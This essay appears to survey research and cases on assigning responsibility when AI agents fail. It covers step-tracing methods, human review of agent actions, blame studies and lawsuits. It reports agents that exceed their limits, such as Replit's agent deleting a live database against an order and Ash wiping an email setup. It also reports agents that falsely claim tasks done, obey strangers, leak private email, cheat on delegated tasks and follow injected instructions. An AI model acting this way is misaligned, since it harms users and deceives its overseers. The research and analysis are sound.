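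The TraceElephant figures come from different runs, and Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently. They also showed the tracing model the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy at identifying the decisive step from the record fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Guo and colleagues never supplied the answer. In the invoice case, the head of payments would have the correct answer, since the supplier could tell her the right account.

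In and colleagues scored how well a model ranked the steps, giving more credit when the steps that most experts had flagged came near the top, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The best single model scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. These scores cannot be converted into accuracy.

Results on natural failures are a better guide for an organisation investigating a real incident than results on inserted errors. BLADE found the decisive step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs with an inserted error, but in only 31.0% of that system's natural failures. Run length probably explains some of the difference, because accuracy on the inserted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Inserted errors can also leave clues. Guo and colleagues found that the lead agent's notes revealed the altered step in 636 of 811 runs, so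 they removed those notes before testing.

Training a model specifically to trace failures can help. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that was trained on failures with known causes and outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Zheng and colleagues found that small models also hold more information about the decisive step than appears in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the decisive step. With one Qwen model, the best prompt found the step in 14.3% of the short runs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. The probe learned from labelled failures, so it may partly have learned where in a run mistakes tend to occur. It also outputs a step without a reason, so an investigator could use the result as a lead but could not give it to a manager as an explanation.

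### What fuller records change

The Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues judge that this gap makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to trace reliably. Their own records include each agent's instructions, the messages and documents it was given, and the results its tools returned.

They measured the effect by removing information. With the full record, their best method that did not re-run anything reached 66% agent accuracy and 30% step accuracy. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these fell to 54% and 17%. In the invoice case, the payment agent's output would show only that it had entered the old account number. Its input would show whether the retrieval agent had also passed on the date of the bank record, and so whether the payment agent had ignored a warning or never received one.

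Early mistakes remained hard to find even with full records. In Magentic-One's runs, Chen and colleagues' method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An early mistake may look harmless until later agents have built on it. The invoice case is an example, because the old account number entered the process well before any money moved.

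Recording where information came from also helps less than one might expect. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Tracing the answer back to the program would cast suspicion on it even though its result was correct.

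BLADE therefore checks how each agent used what it received. It first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. For up to two of those sources, it then judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it. Finally, it rereads the whole transcript with these findings and chooses the step to blame for the failure. Identifying the sources alone improved step accuracy on three of four sets of runs and slightly reduced it on the other. Adding the checks raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four. The gain is modest, but analysing all 1,228 runs cost only about $1.90, so a company could afford to run this check on every disputed payment.

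In the original invoice case, however, BLADE might find that every agent had used its source faithfully. The retrieval agent reported what the database listed, and the payment agent entered what the retrieval agent reported. BLADE would still have to choose a step from the transcript, which does not include the tool provider's failure to update the database.

### When several corrections would have worked

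Experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. In and colleagues' three annotators each had at least five years of relevant experience, and together they spent about 346 hours annotating. Of the steps that at least one annotator blamed, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. One reason is that they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will find fault with different steps than one who would accept starting with code.

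Ma and colleagues found similar problems in Who&When when they re-checked 29 of its cases. They doubted the official answer in 14, sometimes for more than one reason:

- In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes.
- In five, the fault lay in how two agents had worked together. For example, a lead agent told a browsing agent to click on something that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something irrelevant instead of reporting the problem.
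- In seven, they could see no clear mistake at the official step.

GPT-5 agreed with the official label in 53% of the cases that Ma and colleagues considered certain, but in only 7% of those they considered doubtful. A low score can therefore result from doubtful labels as well as from a poor tracing method.

In and colleagues go further, arguing that earlier researchers underestimated language models because they insisted on one correct answer. This is only partly convincing. The best model ranked steps in long runs much better than chance but far from perfectly. Their annotators could also blame as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than asking for the one decisive step. Chen and colleagues' annotators had a stricter definition and fuller records, and they agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

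Some disagreement would remain even if everyone had perfect information. In the invoice case, at least four corrections would each have prevented the misdirected payment. The planning agent could have added a step to confirm the bank details, the retrieval agent could have flagged the old record, the payment agent could have refused to use it, or the clerk could have called the supplier. Under the usual definition, the earliest mistake is the one that counts, so the planning agent would be at fault, or the retrieval agent if the plan seemed reasonable.

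Chen and colleagues' definition would give a different answer. If a later agent is supposed to catch an earlier mistake and misses it, they treat the missed check as the decisive step, because the run could still have succeeded until then. If the definition were applied to people as well as software, the decisive step would be the clerk's. This definition makes sense for engineers who want to know which safeguard failed, but if a manager used it to decide whom to discipline, the clerk would become a moral crumple zone.

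### Testing a suspected cause

An investigator can test whether a step caused a failure by changing that step and running the task again. Ma and colleagues built a system that does this automatically. It divides a transcript into separate attempts, picks out a suspected mistake in each, rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, and lets the agents continue from there. In tests with Magentic-One, 18% of the failed attempts on one set of tasks and 28% on another succeeded after the change. With a different agent system and a set of mathematics problems, 49% did. Overall, the system confirmed or ruled out between 30% and 60% of the suspected causes and left the rest unresolved.

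A successful repair is good evidence that the failure was avoidable at that point. It is weaker evidence that the original mistake occurred there, since a more helpful instruction might compensate for a problem elsewhere. An agent can act differently on identical prompts, so the investigator should also run the unchanged version several times.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should much more often restore a run at an intermediate point and let the same agent continue. Reading a transcript can reveal that a mistake accompanied a failure, but not whether it caused the failure. They reviewed 41 papers on why agents fail and found at most three in which researchers had used this method.

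Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a restored run can differ from the original without anyone noticing. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored five copies from each and compared them with the original run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once that position was saved too, every copy matched the original. Agreement among re-runs is therefore not enough to prove that they reproduce the original. The final result was the same in every case, and the test used a fixed program in place of an AI model, so it does not show how often such differences would mislead an investigator.

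The head of payments would therefore have to keep a copy of the supplier database as it stood on the day, because someone may have corrected the account number by the time she investigates. The vendor would also have to supply the same model version. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers, so she would have to compare many runs. Suppose the agents chose the old account in 96 of 100 runs with the old record and in 1 of 100 with the corrected one. She could then be confident that the record caused the error, although she would still have to work out who should have kept it current.

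### From a decisive step to an accountable person

These experiments trace a failure to a piece of software, which cannot be held accountable. The person most at fault may never appear in the transcript. For example, a tracing method cannot identify the accounts payable manager who gave one clerk 200 requests a day, because she took no step in the run.

An inquiry that has to name one culprit therefore needs more than a better tracing method. The best published step accuracy on natural failures is only a little above 50% on short runs and below 40% on long ones, so a manager who disciplined people based on these results would often be acting on the wrong step. She can reasonably use the software to shortlist steps, preferably with several different models, since In and colleagues found that a mixture of models ranked steps better than repeated answers from one. She can then test each shortlisted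 step by re-running the task.

If any one of several corrections would have prevented the loss, more evidence will not single one out. This is the problem of many hands again, and the manager has to choose a rule. She could blame whoever made the first mistake, whoever missed the last check, or whoever could have prevented the loss most easily. It would be fairest to choose the rule before knowing who would be blamed under it.

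### Agents of Chaos

Failure attribution starts when someone knows that a task has failed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a messier setting, where it was often unclear whether an agent had done what it reported and whom it was working for. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could send email, post in chat channels, store files and run commands on their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. This person was roughly both the deployer and the named owner. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program, with either Anthropic's Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

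Twenty experts tried to make the agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong, but they did not try to measure how often this happens. Ordinary customers are not usually experts looking for weaknesses, and an ordinary company might not give its agents such broad access. The agents also resisted some attempts. For example, one refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored messages. The cases show that these failures can happen, but a company cannot use them to estimate its own risk.

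**Following other people's instructions.** The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests were not obviously harmful. They listed, created and moved files for a researcher who had no authority over them. One gave another researcher a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address in its refusal.

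If the log recorded only the agent and its owner, an investigator who assumed that the agent's actions reflected its owner's wishes might wrongly conclude that the owner had requested the 124 emails. Shapira and colleagues explain that the agents had been told who their owner was but had no reliable way to verify who was writing to them. Ordinary software could check the sender's identity before an agent acts, as a bank checks a delegation token before making a payment.

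The agents were also inconsistent. Two agents with the same owner and model received the same request to move a file, and only one complied. An investigator could not safely infer from one agent's good behaviour that the other had behaved well.

In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. One agent said it had deleted a confidential email that was still in the mailbox. The same agent announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding in a conversation, and then responded again.

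A false report can keep an inquiry from starting. If the payment agent falsely reported that it had paid the supplier, the deployer might not investigate until the supplier complained. A transcript of the agent's messages would also make the run look successful. This is a practical reason to check agents' reports against system logs, as the joint guidance advises.

### Who was at fault in the first case

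The undeleted email comes from the first case in *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret. She emailed it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its set-up was incomplete. It eventually offered to reset its whole email account as a last resort. She approved this, then approved it again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped the email set-up on its own computer and lost access to its mail. The secret was still on the email provider's server, where Ash's owner found it. He had to reinstall the email software by hand.

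Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates. The usual test for a decisive step does not choose between them, because each could have prevented the outcome:

| Candidate | What would have prevented the reset | What else matters in judging them |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher who asked | Declining the reset | She approved it twice, but had an invitation to test the agent |
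| Ash | Asking its owner first | It cannot bear consequences |
| The owner | Requiring his own approval for destructive commands | He did not know about the request |
| OpenClaw's developers | Building in a check on who may give such commands | They did not choose this agent's permissions |
| The model's developer | Training the model to refuse | It could not know how the owner had set up the email |

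Shapira and colleagues leave the question open. They observe that psychologists study whom people actually blame, philosophers ask whom people should blame, and lawyers ask who is liable, and that these questions may have different answers.

The researchers' description of the experiment supports a firmer answer than they give, because it shows that the people who deployed Ash were responsible for both its permissions and its tools. The researchers suggest that OpenClaw's developers might be at fault for giving Ash unrestricted access to its computer, but they list that access among their own choices for the project. They also attribute the missing deletion tool to an incomplete set-up. With a deletion tool, Ash could have carried out the request without touching the rest of the account, and with narrower permissions it could not have reset the account at all.

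This is hardly a criticism of a laboratory experiment, since its purpose was to find out what would go wrong. If the same thing happened in a business, the person who approved the reset would deserve much of the blame, provided she knew the account belonged to someone else. But the deployer would still owe an explanation to everyone whose email went unanswered. Those people would have had no say in the agent's permissions and might never learn that a stranger had asked for the reset.

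## Studies of people: blame, review and ownership

Psychologists can find out whom people blame by giving different groups the same story with one detail changed. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments of this kind with British and American participants. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. The ratings for Brown and the AI did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both completely.

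### Whom people blame

In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78 points of blame and Brown 45. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the bank, he got 87 points and the AI 47. When the AI chose the method, it got 74 and Brown 50. The ratings barely changed when Brown only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign and the AI set itself the goal of raising it. Participants therefore seem to have cared mainly about who had chosen to commit the crime.

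In the third experiment, 160 new participants read versions in which an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table compares the average blame for a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role in the story | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack the bank to get it | 94 | 74 |

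The human got at least 20 points more than the AI in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having less freedom to refuse. A person who carries out a criminal order could have said no, so obeying suggests that she shared the aim. Each row compares groups from different experiments, and the later group was seven years older on average, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

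The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, which had either skipped security tests or ignored a result showing that the system could attack banks. Participants judged that the developer had caused the losses about as much as Brown when he ordered the hacking, and about as much as the AI when the AI chose it. Adding the developer had little effect on ratings of the AI but lowered ratings of Brown, especially in the version where the AI chose the method, even though that version now mentioned that he had left the system unsupervised.

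In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the method, Brown's blame fell from 50 points to 28, although he had made the same request.

None of the stories included someone who approved the AI's action, so they do not directly test whether people would turn a clerk into a moral crumple zone. Earlier findings are mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, and another study in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a company for the same decision.

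### Why public blame is a poor guide to responsibility

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when an AI had chosen the crime. But Matthias argued that such blame would be unjust, and evidence that people assign it does not show that it is fair.

The fifth experiment gives a reason for doubt. Brown's blame fell by over 40% when the story split the AI into two parts, even though what he did and what he could have known, which should determine his blame, stayed the same. A company could take advantage of this. In the invented invoice case, an incident report that described three agents and three outside suppliers might make the finance employee look less blameworthy than one that mentioned only "the payment system". A report that left out the manager who set the clerk's workload might make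 the clerk look more blameworthy.

Public blame also differs from liability. An AI system given 74 points of blame cannot compensate the bank's customers, and a court must consider questions that participants did not, such as whether the defendant owed the victim a duty. The deployer in the invoice case would owe the supplier $48,000 even if everyone in a survey blamed the database. Ordinary intuitions still matter in court because judges and juries rely partly on common sense to decide what caused a harm. But they hear disputed evidence, whereas the participants read a paragraph that presented the facts as certain.

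### Delegation and dishonesty

Some people may prefer to give vague instructions because this lets them benefit from wrongdoing they never requested. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling task that researchers often use to study cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents whatever the dice showed.

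In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. They could instruct the program in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls, and how | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| The program, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| The program, trained on example data the participant chose | About 50% |
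| The program, following a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the roll was a two, while those who used the dial could ask for profit and let the program misreport the roll. The results were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

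Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as at least partly dishonest, so not all of the 85% in this group wanted the program to cheat as much as possible. The stakes were also tiny. But even participants who had to write explicit rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

The results were less alarming when participants gave instructions in ordinary language, as companies usually do with agents. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-rolling task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, much as with explicit rules. There was no clear difference between instructions to a language model and instructions to a person. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from models than from people.

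The agents' behaviour differed much more. Across the two tasks, people asked to cheat fully did so only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models did so about 60% to 95% of the time. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. A general reminder about fairness did little to reduce cheating by most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

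A manager who delegates to an AI agent instead of a human bookkeeper loses a safeguard she may never have noticed, because the bookkeeper might refuse to carry out a dishonest plan. Suppose a finance director tells the payment agents to eliminate late payments by any means. She has not told them to skip the check on bank details, but she could guess that they might. It would be reasonable to hold her accountable for the shortcuts that such a goal makes likely, as well as any she requested. She could reduce the risk by forbidding particular shortcuts, and the company should keep a record of her exact instruction. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

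People sometimes give vague goals without trying to avoid blame. In the invoice case, the employee who asked the agents to pay the week's invoices had nothing to gain from a wrong payment. Her instruction left room for an honest mistake, which a reviewer might catch.

### How well people review agents' actions

Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, especially after it has worked well. They also get tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that people clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

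Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of these problems. In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do.

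The largest source of data on approvals is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic also ran a better test, in which it showed testers dangerous commands that they ought to reject. According to the blog Hyrax, they stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

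Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. Researchers without a product to promote have also found that people miss many bad actions, though not as many. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. They averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

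Some actions that Yan counted as overreach might be welcome in real life. For example, 88% of these participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Nothing real was at stake, so participants may also have been less careful than they would be with their own money.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could let the agent act, require it to ask first or forbid the action, and people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action that overreached, they approved it 66.8% of the time. They blocked less overreach than the people who reviewed everything, but felt no less in control, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that review works. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the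 comparison between the groups less certain than the approval rates within each.

Better information seems to help reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only this last request cannot detect the problem.

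The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
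| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, since the range of plausible differences includes zero. Both the last screen and the full log took more effort to use than the short description. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Their volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so they had little time to get tired. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers more reason to be suspicious than most office workers have.

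### The clerk's day

In the invented invoice case, the clerk receives 200 requests a day. If breaks leave seven working hours, each request gets at most 126 seconds. Suppose that 1% of the requests, or two a day, contain an error such as a duplicate invoice or an incorrect amount. (The earlier figure of one in 10,000 covered only payments to outdated accounts.) If the clerk catches half of the faulty requests, one bad payment goes out every day, or 250 in a working year.

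The table replaces the assumed catch rate of one half with rates from the experiments. The tasks in those experiments differed from the clerk's, so the results illustrate a range and do not predict what would happen in this office.

| Source of the catch rate | Errors caught | Bad payments per day | Bad payments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 50% | 1.0 | 250 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 1.1 | 275 |
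| Hossain and colleagues, consequences screen | 76% | 0.5 | 121 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | 0.8 | 202 |
| Anthropic's testers, whole session | 14% | 1.7 | 432 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 1.9 | 475 |

The clerk's 126 seconds per request is long by the standard of these experiments. At the eight seconds per decision in Yan's study, the clerk could finish all 200 requests in under half an hour, but those participants only had to read a screen. Suppose 30 of the 200 requests need a six-minute call to the supplier to confirm an account. The calls take three hours, which leaves about 85 seconds for each of the other requests. The clerk could manage this only if the screen showed which 30 requests needed a call. If the screen omitted the age of the bank record, even a fully alert clerk would approve the $48,000 payment.

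More careful review also delays good payments. Volunteers who saw the consequences screen rejected 14.2% of safe requests. At that rate, the clerk would hold up 28 correct payments a day to catch one or two wrong ones. With the short description, the clerk would hold up about 16 correct payments. The real number might be lower, since a clerk who knows that errors are rare would probably be less suspicious than the volunteers. Someone still has to check the rejected payments, and a company that doesn't provide time for this gives the clerk a reason to approve payments they would otherwise reject.

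### Override rate and response time

IMDA proposes two indicators of whether human oversight is working. The first is the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action. A low rate may mean that they approve everything automatically. The second is response time. A short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Most approval software can record both, but neither measures whether reviewers catch errors.

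If 1% of the clerk's requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer has an override rate of 1%. A clerk who rejects two requests at random each day has the same rate but catches a wrong one only about once every 50 days. A high rate might mean that the clerk is careful, that the agents have become worse, or that the clerk rejects anything unfamiliar.

The override rate can also fall because people have changed how they supervise. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. A manager who counted only rejected prompts would miss these interruptions.

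Response time is misleading in other ways. Hossain's volunteers who had the consequences screen responded faster and approved fewer unsafe requests than those who had the full log. A long response time may mean only that the clerk left a request open during lunch. If managers reward slower decisions, clerks can learn to wait before clicking. An average can also hide good practice, since a clerk who approves routine payments in ten seconds and uses the saved time to call suppliers may catch more errors than one who spends a minute on every payment.

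IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. This could identify a careless reviewer, but in an office where nearly everyone approves requests without reading them, it will single out the reviewer who does read them. Managers should treat all these figures as reasons to investigate further, not as targets or grounds for discipline.

The planted errors described earlier are a more direct measure, but a company needs enough of them. If the clerk catches 10 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but planting 100 errors at two per workday would take ten weeks. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, because a clerk who easily spots a misspelled company name may still miss an outdated account.

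### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Reviewers can refuse, but *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found workers who had to defend decisions they could not change. The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the participant's workplace, where the participant also demonstrated the system.

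The doctors in the study could overrule the AI, so they made the decisions they answered for. But in finance, software approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One banker said that customers who are refused ask the person in front of them why, not the system. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the other that he did not know why and was sorry.

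Staff also saw cases in which the software seemed to miss something important, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical problem or a natural disaster. They had few ways to record the exception or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker remains accountable for a decision that the AI now has the authority to make. They argue that these workers need a way to correct a case, as well as explanations they can pass on, including what a customer could change to get a different answer.

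The management interviews are closer to the clerk's situation. The AI assigned shifts or recommended decisions, and workers were formally allowed to reject its advice, but they had to explain themselves only when they did. One recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A company could create the same pressure by making the clerk write a reason for each rejection but not for each approval. The clerk would then have a good reason not to stop a payment, despite having the authority to do so. Requiring a short reason for both, at least for large payments, would remove that bias.

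Interviews with 16 people chosen for contrast cannot show how common a problem is, though they can reveal how it arises. The researchers did not interview the managers who had bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. Most of the systems were scheduling, loan or diagnostic software, not agents that plan and act through tools, so the findings apply to agents only by analogy.

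A longer study had similar findings. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a July article in *Harvard Business Review* by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, who spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made. Workers who learned nothing new from these conversations often felt pushed to go along with the AI.

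### What experts and companies say about ownership

Many experts recommend naming a person to answer for an agent. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel whether responsible governance would fail if it treated agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles, of the 29 experts who responded, 17% strongly agreed, 55% agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

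The majority worried mainly that organisations would use the word "autonomous" to avoid responsibility. Amit Shah, a chief executive, called this "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance must fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine for low-stakes decisions. The experts may have disagreed partly because they understood "autonomous" differently. The percentages describe the views of 29 invited experts and cannot show which kind of governance works.

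The article recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because a company can name someone much more easily than it can reform a system, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first. The two are compatible if the named person has real authority over the system and naming her does not excuse anyone else. Taken literally, naming a human for every decision is impractical when agents make thousands of small choices a day. A table of decision owners, like the one for the invoice case, is more realistic.

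There is little survey evidence on how many companies have done this. BCG (2025) reported from its annual survey with *MIT Sloan Management Review* that 35% of companies were exploring agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon. It also reported that few had developed the management frameworks agentic AI would require. Developments Today's *AI agents are becoming a governance problem, not just a productivity tool* cites a 2026 survey by the Deloitte AI Institute in which only 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. That figure appeared in a sponsored article produced with a Deloitte technology practice. Both BCG and Deloitte sell advice on adopting AI, so neither is disinterested.

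Neither figure counts named owners. A company could give every agent an owner and still consider its governance immature, or call its governance mature because it has a policy that nobody follows. Even a survey question about owners would measure what executives believe or want to report. An auditor could learn more by picking 30 of a company's agents at random, asking who owns each one, and calling those people to ask whether they know about the agent and how they would switch it off.

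## Incidents and lawsuits

When an AI system harms someone, the people involved have to settle who is accountable while they still disagree about the facts. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled on an early example, a dispute over a plane ticket.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not give the reduction to people who had already travelled. It refused his claim and offered him a $200 voucher instead. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

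In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

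Moffatt had kept a screenshot, so nobody could dispute what the chatbot had told him. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But if a company has to honour what its software tells customers, it would be strange to let the company disown actions the software takes that affect them.

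### Mobley v. Workday

Air Canada had deployed the chatbot, so it was the obvious defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing the software vendor instead. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every one turned him down. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggests nobody had read his application.

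American discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was neither, because its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let a discrimination claim against the company proceed. She reasoned that if employers had given Workday the job of rejecting candidates, Workday could legally be their agent. She distinguished this from a company that sells employers a spreadsheet, which would not be their agent because the employers would still be applying their own criteria. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

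In May 2025, a judge allowed an age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Applicants aged 40 or over who had been rejected could apply to join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. The judge found the applicants' claims similar enough to proceed together at that stage. She did not find that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it does.

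Applicants see that they were rejected but not why, while Workday and its customers hold the scores and settings. Mobley could survive a motion to dismiss without this evidence because the judge had to assume that his allegations were true, but he would need it to win. If he wins, the employers may also be liable, since a principal and its agent can both be held responsible. Workday could not rely on contract terms that make its customers responsible for how they use the software, because the applicants never agreed to those terms.

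### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

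Lemkin published screenshots as he went along, and they spread widely. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and an internal investigation. Replit also began separating the databases its agent experiments on from the ones customers rely on, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

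The agent was able to delete the database because it had permission to do so. Lemkin had given it a written instruction, but he needed a technical restriction, and he complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Many people quoted the agent's explanation that it had panicked, but this explains little, since a model can generate a confession as easily as an excuse.

He had still chosen to experiment with a new tool and to keep real records where it could reach them. A court might have divided the loss between him and Replit, or enforced any limit on liability in the contract. Replit accepted responsibility within days, so no court had to decide. It might have done so more slowly for a customer without a large audience.

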